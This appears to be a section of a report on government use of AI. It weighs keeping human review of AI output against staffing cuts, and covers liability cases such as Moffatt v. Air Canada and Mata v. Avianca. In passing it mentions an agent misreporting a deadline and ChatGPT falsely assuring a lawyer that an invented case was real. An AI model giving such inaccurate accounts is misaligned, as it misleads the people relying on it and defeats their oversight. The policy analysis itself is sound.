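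### Whether to keep the human check

Some officials think governments can no longer afford to have a person check what AI does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back, but only with minimal privileges for the tools, good risk management and continuous monitoring of the networks.

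Rojas was talking mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. His safeguards, which come from computer security, can stop an agent from opening files it shouldn't, but they would not reveal that it had read the right file and misreported the deadline.

Whether employees have time to check AI output depends on how much of it there is. Six four-minute checks a day take up 5% of an eight-hour day, which an office could manage. But if an agent produces 100 results a day, checking each for four minutes takes six hours and forty minutes, which would leave one employee little time for other work. Cutting staff while adding AI makes this worse, since fewer people have to check more output. An agency could check a random sample, or only the results that affect someone's rights. It could also require each result to come with the passage that supports it.

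Another speaker at the conference, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun given to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". His argument is about who should be responsible for the result, and it doesn't show that the person in the loop will catch the errors. Rojas would also still lack the staff.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies with the evidence on what people can do, and concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by legitimizing flawed tools. An agency can buy a system it knows to be unreliable, point to the official who reviews each decision, and blame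 that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show by experiment that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

Much of the evidence on chatbots, such as the trial of physicians trained to use AI in Pakistan, supports the first part of Green's argument. The staff rules at HHS, IHS and DOE also fit his description fairly well, since they make employees responsible for accuracy without evidence that employees can ensure it. But Green wrote about algorithms that help make particular kinds of decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant. A department can test one such tool in an experiment more easily than it can test a chatbot that people use for thousands of tasks, although it could test the chatbot on the most common tasks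 and those that affect the public most.

The best counterargument comes from the child-abuse call screeners. When the tool gave wrong scores, the staff were the only safeguard, and they reduced the damage. No one had tested for the fault because no one knew about it. Removing the staff from the decision would have meant following every wrong score. Officials may also know things that aren't in the file, and someone refused a benefit can ask a person to explain and reconsider the decision.

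These positions are more compatible than they sound. Green objects to treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a tool is safe, but he doesn't want agencies to hand decisions over to algorithms. A department could keep requiring staff to check the chatbot's answers without counting those checks as a safeguard until it had measured how many planted errors staff catch. If they caught 40%, the department could use that figure to calculate the remaining risk and decide whether the chatbot was good enough for the task. It might decide that the chatbot was not good enough for some tasks, such as quoting eligibility rules to the public.

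### Who answers for a wrong answer

Courts and tribunals have so far been unwilling to let an organization blame its chatbot. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it told him he could apply for the reduction after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy.

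Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. In effect, the airline remained responsible even though it had given him the means to verify the answer and he hadn't used them. Blanchard and colleagues take this case as a sign that disclosing possible errors offers organizations limited protection.

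The case has limited weight because this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada was not relying on a prominent warning that the chatbot might be wrong. A clear disclaimer beside the answer might have helped the airline somewhat, but it would have helped Moffatt only if it had led him to open the link.

Lawyers have had even less success blaming the tool. Courts have treated invented citations as a professional failure to verify rather than excusable software errors, as Blanchard and colleagues also note. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases was real. ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases, but he did not look there. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, but said that using AI for assistance was not inherently improper.

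The lawyer did attempt a check, in the loosest sense, so a duty to "verify" would not have told him what he had failed to do. The court expected him to read the cases. Professional rules can demand this because a lawyer has the databases and the training, and signs the document. A new benefits clerk may lack the databases and training and may not sign anything, even if her department's policy makes her just as responsible.

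Unlike Moffatt, a person who relies on wrong advice from a government office may get no compensation. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that the government could not be made to pay him money that the law did not authorize, even though he had followed its advice. The same reasoning applies whether the wrong rule came from an old leaflet or a chatbot. If a clerk at a federal agency passes on a wrong earnings limit from ChatGPT, the agency can hold her responsible, but the person who relied on it may still not get the money.
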